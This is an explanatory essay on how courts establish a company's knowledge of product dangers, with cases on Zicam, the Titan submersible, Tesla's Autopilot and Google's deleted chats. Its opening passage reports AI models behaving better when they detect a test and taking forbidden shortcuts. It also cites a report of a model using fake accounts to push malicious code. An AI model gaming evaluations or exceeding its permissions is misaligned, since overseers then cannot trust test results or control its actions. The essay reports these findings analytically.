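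Evidence from other tests is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of 10 to 37 percentage points. The real tasks, drawn from anonymised records of coding work, only roughly matched the test cases. The models said they were being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 23% of the real tasks.

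The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, it succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them that this was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the scores substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered them substantially.

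People usually fear that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested, and a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found this pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

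A court therefore can't take either a good or a bad test score at face value. If a plaintiff finds an alarming result in OpenAI's files, the company can reply that the model does better in real use. A plaintiff can argue that a company's reassuring result came about because the model detected that it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic already disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the test.

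OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in the company's test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for ranking models. It also acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested can make results too high or too low, and that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A company that has published this has notice of the problem. If it later defends a model by pointing to a clean test, plaintiffs can ask whether it checked that result against real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

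### When a few reports matter

Companies also receive weak evidence of harm, such as a few complaints that could be coincidence. They often wait until the numbers are statistically significant, which usually means that a pattern at least as strong would appear less than 5% of the time if the product were harmless.

Suppose 1,000 patients use the pump in hot weather. About two would normally collapse over a summer for unrelated reasons, but five do. Chance alone would produce five or more collapses about 5.3% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, even though patients are collapsing at two and a half times the expected rate. A company that waited for a sixth collapse before acting would be using a convention for publishing research to make a safety decision.

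Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a cold remedy, and had received reports that people who used the nasal version lost their sense of smell. Zicam products brought in 70% of its revenue, according to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. Investors sued because the company had not told them about the reports. Matrixx argued that reports of harm cannot matter to investors unless there are enough of them to be statistically significant. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to adopt that rule in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011).

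Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for a unanimous Court that this argument wrongly treated statistical significance as the only reliable sign of causation. As Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test* explains, doctors and the Food and Drug Administration regularly act on other evidence, so a reasonable investor might too. Such evidence can be necessary because rare harms may never produce enough cases for a statistically significant result, and it would be unethical to run a trial to see how many more people lose their sense of smell.

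The Court held that investors needed "something more" than the existence of reports, because people who take a medicine also fall ill for other reasons. In Matrixx's case, researchers and doctors had contacted the company about more than ten patients, and older studies had linked zinc, Zicam's active ingredient, to loss of smell. The Court accepted the source of the reports and a plausible mechanism in place of the significance test Matrixx wanted.

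Matrixx had also issued a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam, but as Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* points out, the company had run no studies of the question. A company can say there is "no evidence of harm" without having looked for any, so the statement is reassuring only if the company did look.

The Court thought the allegations supported a strong inference that Matrixx kept quiet because it understood how the reports would affect its share price, not because it thought them meaningless. The case was at an early stage, so the justices decided only that the suit could go ahead. They did not decide whether Zicam had harmed anyone or whether Matrixx had committed fraud.

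*Matrixx* concerns what investors need to know, and a court hearing an injury case does not have to follow it. But its reasoning applies well to the question of notice, because what a company should do about a weak signal depends on how burdensome the response would be. Five collapses may be too few to justify recalling every pump, but they easily justify a week of testing in a hot room.

### When not testing is a fault

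American courts have long expected manufacturers to look for dangers in their own products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court ruled that a manufacturer is held to the knowledge of an expert and must test its product and do research in proportion to the danger. Other courts treat a failure to test as part of a claim about bad design or missing warnings, not as a separate claim. A California appeal court did so in the breast implant case *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), partly because nobody could say what the missing long-term tests would have found.

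The plaintiff's main difficulty is proving what a skipped test would have found. Failing to test a pump causes an injury only if the test would have revealed the fault and the company would have acted on it. If the pump fails in hot weather, the patient's expert can run one in a hot room and show the jury the fault. It is much harder to reconstruct what six more months of testing would have found in an AI model.

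Whether a company was at fault for skipping a test depends largely on why it skipped it. If the test was impossible because no instrument could have detected the pump's fault when the company sold it, the company may have a defence that the risk was undiscoverable. Even then, it could have sold fewer pumps at first, added the cut-off or told patients what it did not know.

Hand's formula applies to a possible but costly test as it does to any other precaution. The benefit of a test is the chance that it finds a fault multiplied by the harm the company could then prevent. If a hot-room test costs $50,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would cause $20 million of harm, its expected benefit is $1 million and skipping it is negligent. Proving a failure rate below one in ten million would take 30 million doses and cost $600 million at $20 a dose, and few courts would expect a company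 to pay for that.

A company may also skip a cheap and feasible test because it fears the result. This is the most blameworthy reason, and it can amount to wilful blindness if managers already believed the fault was probably there. In the records, skipping a test out of fear can look the same as skipping it to save money. Evidence that helps to distinguish the two includes whether anyone asked what the test would cost, whether the company paid for similar tests on less important parts, and how it treated the person who proposed the test.

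### OceanGate and the *Titan*

All three explanations come up in the case of the *Titan*, a submersible that the American company OceanGate used to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. It imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's founder and chief executive. In August 2025, the U.S. Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation published a report of more than 300 pages with 17 recommendations, according to the Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its own report that October.

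Submersibles that go this deep usually carry people in a metal sphere, a shape and material that engineers understand well. *Titan*'s passengers sat in a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. Carbon fibre is strong and light, but manufacturers build it up in layers, and repeated pressure can pull the layers apart (delamination). Few people had experience of how such a hull would age, so *Titan* was hard to evaluate.

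Submersible builders normally ask a classification society, an independent body of engineers, to check the design and construction against published rules. OceanGate refused, arguing in a 2019 blog post that explaining every innovation to outsiders would slow its work and that most accidents come from operators' mistakes rather than faulty vessels. The argument had some merit because the existing rules did not fit a carbon-fibre hull. But when no standard test exists, an outside reviewer is one of the few people who can tell a company that its own tests are too weak.

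*Titan* had come back from 87 dives. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a risk of 3.4% per dive, which is already alarming for a passenger vessel, and the rule makes *Titan* look safer than the record justifies. Many of the dives were much shallower than a dive to the *Titanic*. OceanGate had also replaced the original hull after it cracked in 2019, so the early dives had tested a different one. Most importantly, each deep dive could weaken the hull, so a longer record of survival could mean that it was closer to failing.

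### David Lochridge's warnings

In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first hull and gave Rush and other managers a written report. He had seen flaws in samples of the carbon fibre, and he wanted the company to scan the hull for hidden gaps between its layers. He also objected that the viewport's maker had rated it to only 1,300 metres. OceanGate dismissed him within days.

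Lochridge complained to the federal agency that protects workplace whistleblowers. OceanGate sued him for breach of contract, he countersued, and they settled that November. He repeated his account under oath at the Coast Guard's public hearing in 2024. The board criticised the whistleblower agency for handling his complaint slowly and saw this as a missed chance for the government to step in.

This is unusually good evidence of notice. Lochridge was responsible for the subject, and he reported specific defects to the chief executive before he had any quarrel with the company. According to his court filing, OceanGate told him that the hull was too thick to scan. If that was true, the test he wanted was impossible, but the company could still have tested more sample hulls until they broke, sent *Titan* down repeatedly without passengers, or hired an outside reviewer.

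Lochridge's evidence is limited because he inspected the first hull, and it was the second that imploded. Rush could not have learned from his report that the replacement hull had delaminated in 2022. But Lochridge did tell him that OceanGate was relying on a material it had not tested enough, and that remained true after the company changed the hull.

### The bang in 2022

OceanGate answered its critics with a monitoring system that used microphones to detect breaking fibres and strain gauges to measure how the hull deformed under pressure. Rush said this would warn the pilot in time to turn back. Lochridge had objected in his court filing that the warning might come only milliseconds before an implosion.

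In July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang at the end of dive 80. Rush attributed it to the hull shifting in its frame. The NTSB concluded that the hull had delaminated, and Ladkin describes the signs of this as clear in *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* (2025). Newser's *Engineering Was Flawed for Titan, NTSB Decides* (2025) reports that the hull suffered more damage after dive 82 and kept deteriorating until dive 88. OceanGate continued to use it and stored it over the winter in conditions that probably weakened it further, according to PortNews.

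The monitoring system had therefore recorded a warning about 11 months before the disaster. The two inquiries describe OceanGate's response differently. The Coast Guard board found that the company failed to investigate anomalies from earlier dives. The NTSB blamed a flawed analysis of the data and concluded that OceanGate did not know the hull was damaged, according to *NTSB Finds OceanGate’s Poor Design and Missed Damage Led to Titan Disaster* (Schuler, 2025). *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025) gives the same finding.

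These findings are compatible, but they support different levels of fault. If OceanGate misread the data, it lacked actual knowledge that the hull had delaminated. But the bang and the readings gave it notice, and a competent analysis would have revealed the damage, so constructive knowledge is easy to show. Recklessness depends on what Rush thought. He piloted the last dive himself, which is strong evidence that he did not expect the hull to fail that day. It is weaker evidence that he thought the design was safe, because people sometimes accept serious risks for themselves and impose them on others.

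The Coast Guard board found that Rush ignored safety warnings and evaded regulations, and that his negligence contributed to the deaths of the other four people aboard, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*. It also described a workplace where the threat of dismissal discouraged staff from raising concerns. The board said the case would probably have gone to the Department of Justice if Rush had survived.

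### Why an inquiry can find more than a court

The board's finding of "negligence" is not a verdict, since no jury heard the case against Rush and he could not respond to it. The investigators also knew that the hull had imploded, which makes earlier warnings seem clearer than they did to the people who received them. Even so, an inquiry has several advantages over a trial in a case like this.

A court answers the questions the parties bring to it, and the parties can stop at any time, as Meta and the states did. Lochridge and OceanGate settled in 2018, so no court tested his warnings. The families of *Titan*'s passengers could not have ended the Coast Guard's inquiry by settling. The Coast Guard's board could also take evidence that a judge might exclude as hearsay or irrelevant to a particular claim, and could consider the design, the culture and the regulators' failures together. It did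 not have to meet a standard of proof in showing that a specific omission caused a specific loss. The NTSB could have engineers examine the recovered wreckage and the monitoring data without first surviving a motion to dismiss.

Partly because inquiries have this freedom, Congress has restricted the use of their reports in court. Federal law bars the NTSB's conclusions from civil suits for damages, and a similar law covers Coast Guard reports on marine casualties. The family of Paul-Henri Nargeolet, a French *Titanic* expert who died aboard OceanGate's submersible, sued the company in 2024. They can use the reports to find witnesses and records, but they cannot present the findings to a jury as evidence.

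## The Autopilot trial: proving knowledge about an opaque system

The ban on using NTSB reports in court also affected *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Miami about Autopilot, the driver-assistance software in Tesla's cars. Autopilot could steer within a lane and hold a set speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew some drivers would stop watching.

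On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot would go no faster than 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

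McGee admitted fault from the start, telling the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed, and that it was his job, not the car's, to react to the stop sign.

Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not chosen to rely on the software.

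### What the jury had to decide

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo made four claims against Tesla. In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* of 26 June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which of the claims a jury could hear.

Judge Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. They had asked her to wait, since experts had not yet settled how to classify mistakes in AI software. She refused because the plaintiffs still had the burden of proof, even though the technology was new and complex. She also dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said.

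The two remaining claims, defective design and failure to warn, were based on strict liability, so jurors could award compensation without finding that Tesla knew of any danger. Under Florida's consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect.

Tesla's knowledge mattered mainly for punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of one of two kinds of fault:

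- Intentional misconduct means that the company actually knew its conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable, and went ahead anyway.
- Gross negligence means conduct "so reckless or wanting in care" that it amounted to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, the life, safety or rights of the people exposed to it.

Florida's definition of gross negligence is close to recklessness. For carmakers, the state's Supreme Court requires a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter".

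### How the judge screened the experts

Florida requires expert testimony to prove a design defect. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for keeping unreliable expert opinions from jurors. The side offering an expert must show that the witness is qualified, used a reliable method and will help the jury. To judge reliability, courts usually ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often the method is wrong and whether the field accepts it. An expert can also rely on experience, but must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion.

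The plaintiffs' forensic engineer, Alan Moore, offered five opinions about Autopilot, and Judge Bloom admitted three: that it monitored drivers poorly, that it operated on roads it was not designed for, and that it should have warned McGee or braked. She excluded his opinion that releasing "beta" software was dangerous, because he had not explained what Tesla meant by the word or why such software carried more risk. She also excluded his criticism of Tesla's training, because he had not said what better training would include.

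The plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, specialises in the safety of autonomous systems. Video from the car showed that its software had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound a collision warning or brake. Cummings could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own. The plaintiffs' lawyers called the two functions "highly interdependent" and the relationship between them "opaque", because complex algorithms ran them.

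Tesla argued that Cummings did not know enough about how the car's functions interacted to call it defective. Judge Bloom admitted Cummings's opinion because the consumer-expectation test is about how the product performed. Under that test, the plaintiffs did not have to identify the function that failed or describe a better design. This helps people injured by software they cannot inspect. Some other legal systems help them with presumptions that make proof easier. But jurors still had to decide what an ordinary consumer expected of a new technology.

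Tesla (2025) gave another explanation for the video in its August 2025 motion to overturn the verdict, writing that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. If so, the car had not ignored a warning, because the functions that controlled it never received one.

Cummings also had no scientific study or data showing that the name "Autopilot" or Tesla's on-screen message confused drivers. She conceded that no specific study showed Autopilot users looking away to reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers, and that she could only speculate about whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Judge Bloom still let her testify that poor warnings and training had contributed to the crash. Under the law, her testimony had to be reliable but did not have to be certain, and Tesla could question her about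 the gaps in her evidence during cross-examination.

This part of the ruling is open to criticism. Tesla's motion cites a 2023 committee note to the federal rule on experts, which warns judges against treating flaws in an expert's method as questions for the jury. An engineer can say from experience that a sensor in the steering wheel cannot tell where a driver is looking, but without data, experience is a poor guide to whether Autopilot makes drivers distracted more often.

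### Why the case still went to a jury

When deciding whether a case should go to trial, a judge must read disputed evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial. McGee knew that he was responsible for the car, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Judge Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who stays in charge but trusts the first mate to step in. A reasonable juror could believe both parts of his testimony.

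Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Under Florida law, however, an injury can have several causes, and a defect only has to be a substantial one. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot made drivers more likely to be inattentive, and that McGee's carelessness was therefore a foreseeable result of its design.

The owner's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, and repeatedly warned of injury or death. McGee had not read it, which would normally defeat a failure-to-warn claim in Florida. The claim survived because the manual was electronic and Cummings considered it hard to find in the car. The car also displayed messages telling him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Judge Bloom considered these messages closer to instructions than warnings, because they did not mention the danger of ignoring them.

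### The safety board's recommendation

The plaintiffs' best evidence of notice came from the NTSB. After a fatal 2016 crash involving another Tesla on Autopilot, the NTSB concluded that force on the steering wheel was a "poor surrogate" for attention. It recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond. So the NTSB had identified two of the three alleged design defects about two years before McGee's crash.

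Tesla answered that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, later rejected the recommendations, but the letter it cited dates from June 2020, too late to explain what Tesla did before April 2019. Tesla's better argument was that, under guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers, an industry standards body, drivers decide when to use a system like Autopilot. A company could honestly prefer that guidance to the NTSB's advice.

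Judge Bloom relied on the recommendation when she allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages. She reasoned that a jury could find that Tesla disregarded human life to develop its product and maximise profit, because it could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and had received a warning. According to Midpage, she ruled in July that the ban on NTSB reports covered even their factual sections, as well as reports on other crashes. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove Tesla's state of mind at trial without the report that had helped their claim reach trial.

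### A rival's design

General Motors already restricted Super Cruise to suitable highways, a practice called geofencing. Tesla replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, had geofencing. Tesla considered Super Cruise a different kind of product that needed tighter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

Super Cruise shows that geofencing was possible, but not what Tesla knew about the danger of going without it. Evidence about Tesla's own cars was more useful. One of Tesla's experts agreed that the company could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. The software already limited speed by road type, and it would not run if the driver's seatbelt was unfastened or a door was open. Tesla therefore already overrode drivers' choices in some situations, which weakens its argument that drivers alone should decide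 where to use Autopilot.

### Twenty-three strikeouts

Autopilot issued warnings when it did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel. After three warnings, a "strikeout" switched it off for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot, which took him 2.5 minutes on average. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

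Judge Bloom's account does not show that anyone at Tesla read McGee's log before the crash. The log alone therefore mainly supports constructive knowledge, as an unread flag would have in the Tumbler Ridge cases. But the engineers who designed the strikeout presumably knew how easily drivers could reset it.

Tesla answered that McGee's hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds, so a stricter hands-on rule would not have helped. The plaintiffs replied that this was the problem, since he was holding the wheel while looking at the floor. Cummings said a camera monitoring his face would have been more effective. Tesla countered that only four cars had such a camera at the time.

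Under Moore's proposal, each strikeout would have suspended Autopilot for a week. Tesla objected that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Judge Bloom thought the proposal would have helped either way. If McGee had kept misusing Autopilot, he would probably have been under suspension, and if he had changed his habits to avoid suspension, he would have been more attentive. The second half of this argument is weaker because a driver can avoid strikeouts by resting a hand on the wheel without looking at the road.

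### The German survey

In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Cummings used the survey to support her opinion that the name "Autopilot" misled people. Tesla pointed out that McGee himself knew his car was not self-driving.

The survey is weak evidence of what an ordinary consumer expects, because 93% of the drivers did not make this mistake, and German drivers may differ from American ones. It is more useful as evidence of notice. If 7% of 100,000 owners made the same mistake, 7,000 people might trust the car too much, and a company that had seen that figure would have reason to investigate. The survey can show notice only if Tesla had the results before the crash.

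### Musk's statements

The plaintiffs also relied on public claims by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. In 2016 he said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. That September he said the car's radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and start braking, and that "it actually doesn't matter what the object is". A Tesla commercial from the same year said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

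There was no evidence that McGee had heard or read any of Musk's statements. Tesla argued that many of them were about future cars, and that Musk had cautioned that Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights or stop signs. Judge Bloom excluded claims clearly about the future and admitted those about Autopilot in general, because they could help show what an ordinary consumer would expect. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, she also criticised the plaintiffs for taking statements out of context.

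The context of Musk's remarks matters. For example, according to Judge Bloom's order, he claimed two days before the crash that Autopilot was so advanced that it did not require driver monitoring. But in the passage the order quotes, he predicted that the car would need to detect hands on the wheel for at least another six months.

The claim about radar is more relevant because it described how the system would respond to a solid object in its path. But it shows only what Musk told the public, and he may have believed it. To prove that he didn't, the plaintiffs would need evidence that he had seen contrary results. At the close of evidence, Judge Bloom ruled that jurors could not use his statements to decide on punitive damages, because the statements had not caused the crash.

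### Other crashes and the similarity rule

A party that wants to tell jurors about other accidents must usually first show that they were substantially similar to the one in the case. If the insulin pump overdosed a second patient in hot weather, that would help explain the first patient's injury, but an overdose from a pump that someone had dropped in the bath would not. Without this rule, a long list of unrelated accidents could persuade jurors that the product is dangerous.

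Tesla's motion describes three groups of crashes that the plaintiffs wanted to use:

| Crashes | Judge Bloom's ruling | Tesla's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Three recent crashes | Admitted as substantially similar | None of the drivers was looking for a dropped phone |
| Eight that Tesla admitted knowing about, all with inattentive drivers using the steering feature | Excluded at first, then admitted because Tesla had conceded the facts | She had found that the plaintiffs failed to show similarity |
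| Crashes in an NHTSA report | Excluded at first, then admitted under a "more relaxed" test, only to show notice | The appeal court applies the full test to notice as well |

A looser test is arguably justified when the only question is whether the company had notice of a risk. A report can alert a company to inattentive drivers even if the road, speed and obstacle were different. But a crash after April 2019 could not show what Tesla knew before then. Jurors can also learn little about how dangerous Autopilot was from a count of crashes unless they know how many miles people drove with it.

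The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had reported dozens of similar accidents to NHTSA in 2018 and 2019. If Tesla kept no records of Autopilot crashes before March 2018, it could say that it had not seen a pattern in earlier crashes, but the plaintiffs could ask what data supported Musk's 2016 claim that Autopilot was safer than human drivers.

Judge Bloom told jurors to treat the earlier crashes only as evidence that Tesla knew about them, and not to infer that a defect had caused those crashes or that the circumstances were similar. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers still urged the jury to punish it for ignoring a string of similar accidents.

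The similarity rule also limited Tesla's evidence. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, tested three other 2019 cars, a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo, to show that none could have avoided the crash. Judge Bloom excluded daylight tests in which the cars approached a target from behind at 25 miles per hour. She admitted night tests in which they approached a vehicle from the side at about 60, although their driver-assistance features were switched off. She left the jury to decide whether McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator.

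### The verdict

The trial began on 14 July 2025, and the jury returned its verdict in August. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Jurors put the compensatory damages at $129 million, made up of $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company owes only its own share of the compensation:

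0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

$42.6 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had been willing to settle for $60 million before the trial, but Tesla refused.

To award punitive damages, jurors had to find at least gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence. Tesla argues that little evidence remained to support that finding after Judge Bloom excluded the NTSB's reports and barred jurors from using Musk's statements to reach it. She also barred them from basing punitive damages on how Tesla handled the car's data after the crash.

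Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and reports that she found no new arguments in Tesla's motion.

### The appeal

Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. One of the main disputes is over *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to let another crash victim's estate seek punitive damages over Autopilot. That court found that the software was state of the art, meaning it matched the best practice of its time, and met all industry and regulatory standards. It held that Tesla could not be punished for failing to provide technology that did not exist.

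Judge Bloom distinguished this case from *Banner* because *Banner* was at an earlier stage and apparently lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that rivals had avoided it or that Tesla could have fixed it. Tesla replies that the *Banner* plaintiff had completed discovery and cited much the same evidence. It argues that evidence too weak even to support a request for punitive damages cannot be clear and convincing proof at trial. Federal judges applying state law must normally follow state appeals courts, so the outcome may depend on how closely the evidence in the two cases matches.

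A more technical argument could undo the whole verdict. The plaintiffs offered jurors several theories, including the lack of geofencing, weak driver monitoring and the failure to brake. Tesla says nobody can tell which ones the jury accepted, and that under Eleventh Circuit precedent it should get a new trial if the evidence for even one was too weak. The braking theory looks most vulnerable, because Tesla says the plaintiffs never identified a 2019 car that would have stopped.

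Tesla also disputes the size of the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla argues that the cap should be calculated from its own share of the compensation, not the full $129 million, and that the constitutional guarantee of due process allows punitive damages no larger than that share.

| Limit on punitive damages | Maximum punitive award | Tesla's total bill |
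|---|---|---|
| Three times the full $129 million | $387 million, so the $200 million stands | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |

Several outside groups support Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that jurors held McGee primarily responsible. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) object to a duty to adopt features that are not industry standard.

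Tesla also warns that the verdict will discourage innovation. It argues that almost any safety feature may encourage a few drivers to take more risks, and that carmakers will stop adding such features if they have to pay for every reckless driver's crash. This argument is strongest against the claim that the car should have braked. According to Tesla, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may then hit it.

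That argument is less convincing against geofencing, which would have kept Autopilot available on the roads it was designed for. Tesla says that limiting Autopilot to those roads would have deprived drivers of a safety feature elsewhere and reduced the data the company could collect to improve the software. The data argument may also help the plaintiffs, who accuse Tesla of leaving known problems unfixed to gather more data and increase its profits.

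## When records or technical proof are missing

In *Benavides*, both sides could study video and data from the car, but other plaintiffs have much less evidence. An insulin pump maker, for example, may have deleted its messages about the sensor, or the dosing software may be so complicated that no expert can say why it gave the wrong dose. Courts can penalise a company for losing evidence, and they can sometimes find a product defective without knowing what caused the defect.

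### The duty to keep records

In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona defined "spoliation" as destroying or materially altering evidence, or failing to preserve it, for another's use in litigation. The company in that case accused the plaintiff of spoliation, so people who sue also have to keep their messages.

An American company's duty to preserve relevant evidence begins when it becomes involved in a lawsuit or reasonably anticipates one (Perkins Coie, 2021). If the pump maker routinely deleted chats after 30 days, and the engineer's messages were deleted this way a year before the patient collapsed, the company probably broke no duty to the patient. Once the patient's lawyer writes to the company, it must stop automatic deletion for anyone likely to have relevant messages, though a serious complaint might start the duty earlier. If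 the company keeps its internal investigation confidential by arguing that it expected a lawsuit, it will struggle to deny that it also had to preserve evidence.

In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic data. According to the American Association for Justice, a party seeking a remedy must show that the other side should have preserved the data, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it through more discovery. If an engineer's copy of an email is gone but the head of product still has one, the loss doesn't matter under this rule.

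If the loss harms the patient's case, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm, such as letting lawyers tell jurors that messages are missing. Harsher measures require a finding that the company intended to keep the patient from using the data in the lawsuit. Under the rule's text, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, the judge can then tell jurors that they may or must presume the data was unfavourable to the company, which is called an adverse inference. The judge can also enter judgment against the company without a trial.

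Before December 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed an adverse inference for negligence alone, according to the legal article *Rule 37(e)*. The stricter rule that took effect that month covers only electronic data, so some federal courts could still allow the inference if the pump maker carelessly threw away the patient's sensor.

Courts have a good statistical reason to require intent before inferring that deleted messages were damaging. Suppose that 30% of companies with damaging messages would deliberately delete them, but only 3% of companies with harmless messages would. Deliberate deletion is then ten times as likely if the messages were damaging, which makes it strong evidence that they were. But if 90% of both groups delete messages automatically, a routine deletion is not evidence of what the messages said. Requiring intent also means plaintiffs must prove a state of mind,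 and the missing messages may have been the best evidence of it.

### Google's deleted chats

One of the best-documented examples is the antitrust case that Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, brought against Google in 2020 over Google's app store. Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned on chat history. After Epic sued, Google left employees to decide which chats to keep. Some employees moved sensitive discussions into chats they knew would disappear.

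In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve the chats and intended to keep them out of the litigation. At the end of the trial that December, he told jurors they could infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google's case. The jury found that Google had broken antitrust law, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025.

Jurors could reject the inference, and nobody can say how much it influenced them, since they also saw contracts and emails and heard witnesses. In a suit against the pump maker, a similar instruction would let jurors infer that deleted chats showed managers discussing overdoses. The patient would still need evidence that the pump caused the collapse.

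Judge Amit Mehta responded differently to the same practice in the US government's case over Google's search engine. In 2024 he criticised the company for leaving it to employees to preserve records, but he imposed no sanction because the sanctions the government wanted would not have changed his conclusions about Google's liability.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

A company may keep all its records and still be unable to explain a failure. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle broke in a waitress's hand as she put it in a refrigerator. California's Supreme Court let jurors infer that the bottling company had been negligent, although the waitress could not show what the company had done wrong.

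The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law applies similar reasoning to defects. Jurors may infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not solely the result of other causes, such as misuse or a bad repair. The plaintiff does not have to identify the defect.

Judge James Selna reasoned similarly about software in a 2013 case over a Toyota Camry. The driver, Ida St. John, said the car had accelerated by itself, and Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal. Her experts could not identify the exact software fault or reproduce the acceleration, but they had found ways the software could open the throttle. Judge Selna held that a jury could infer a defect from this and the other evidence. Toyota soon began settling such suits.

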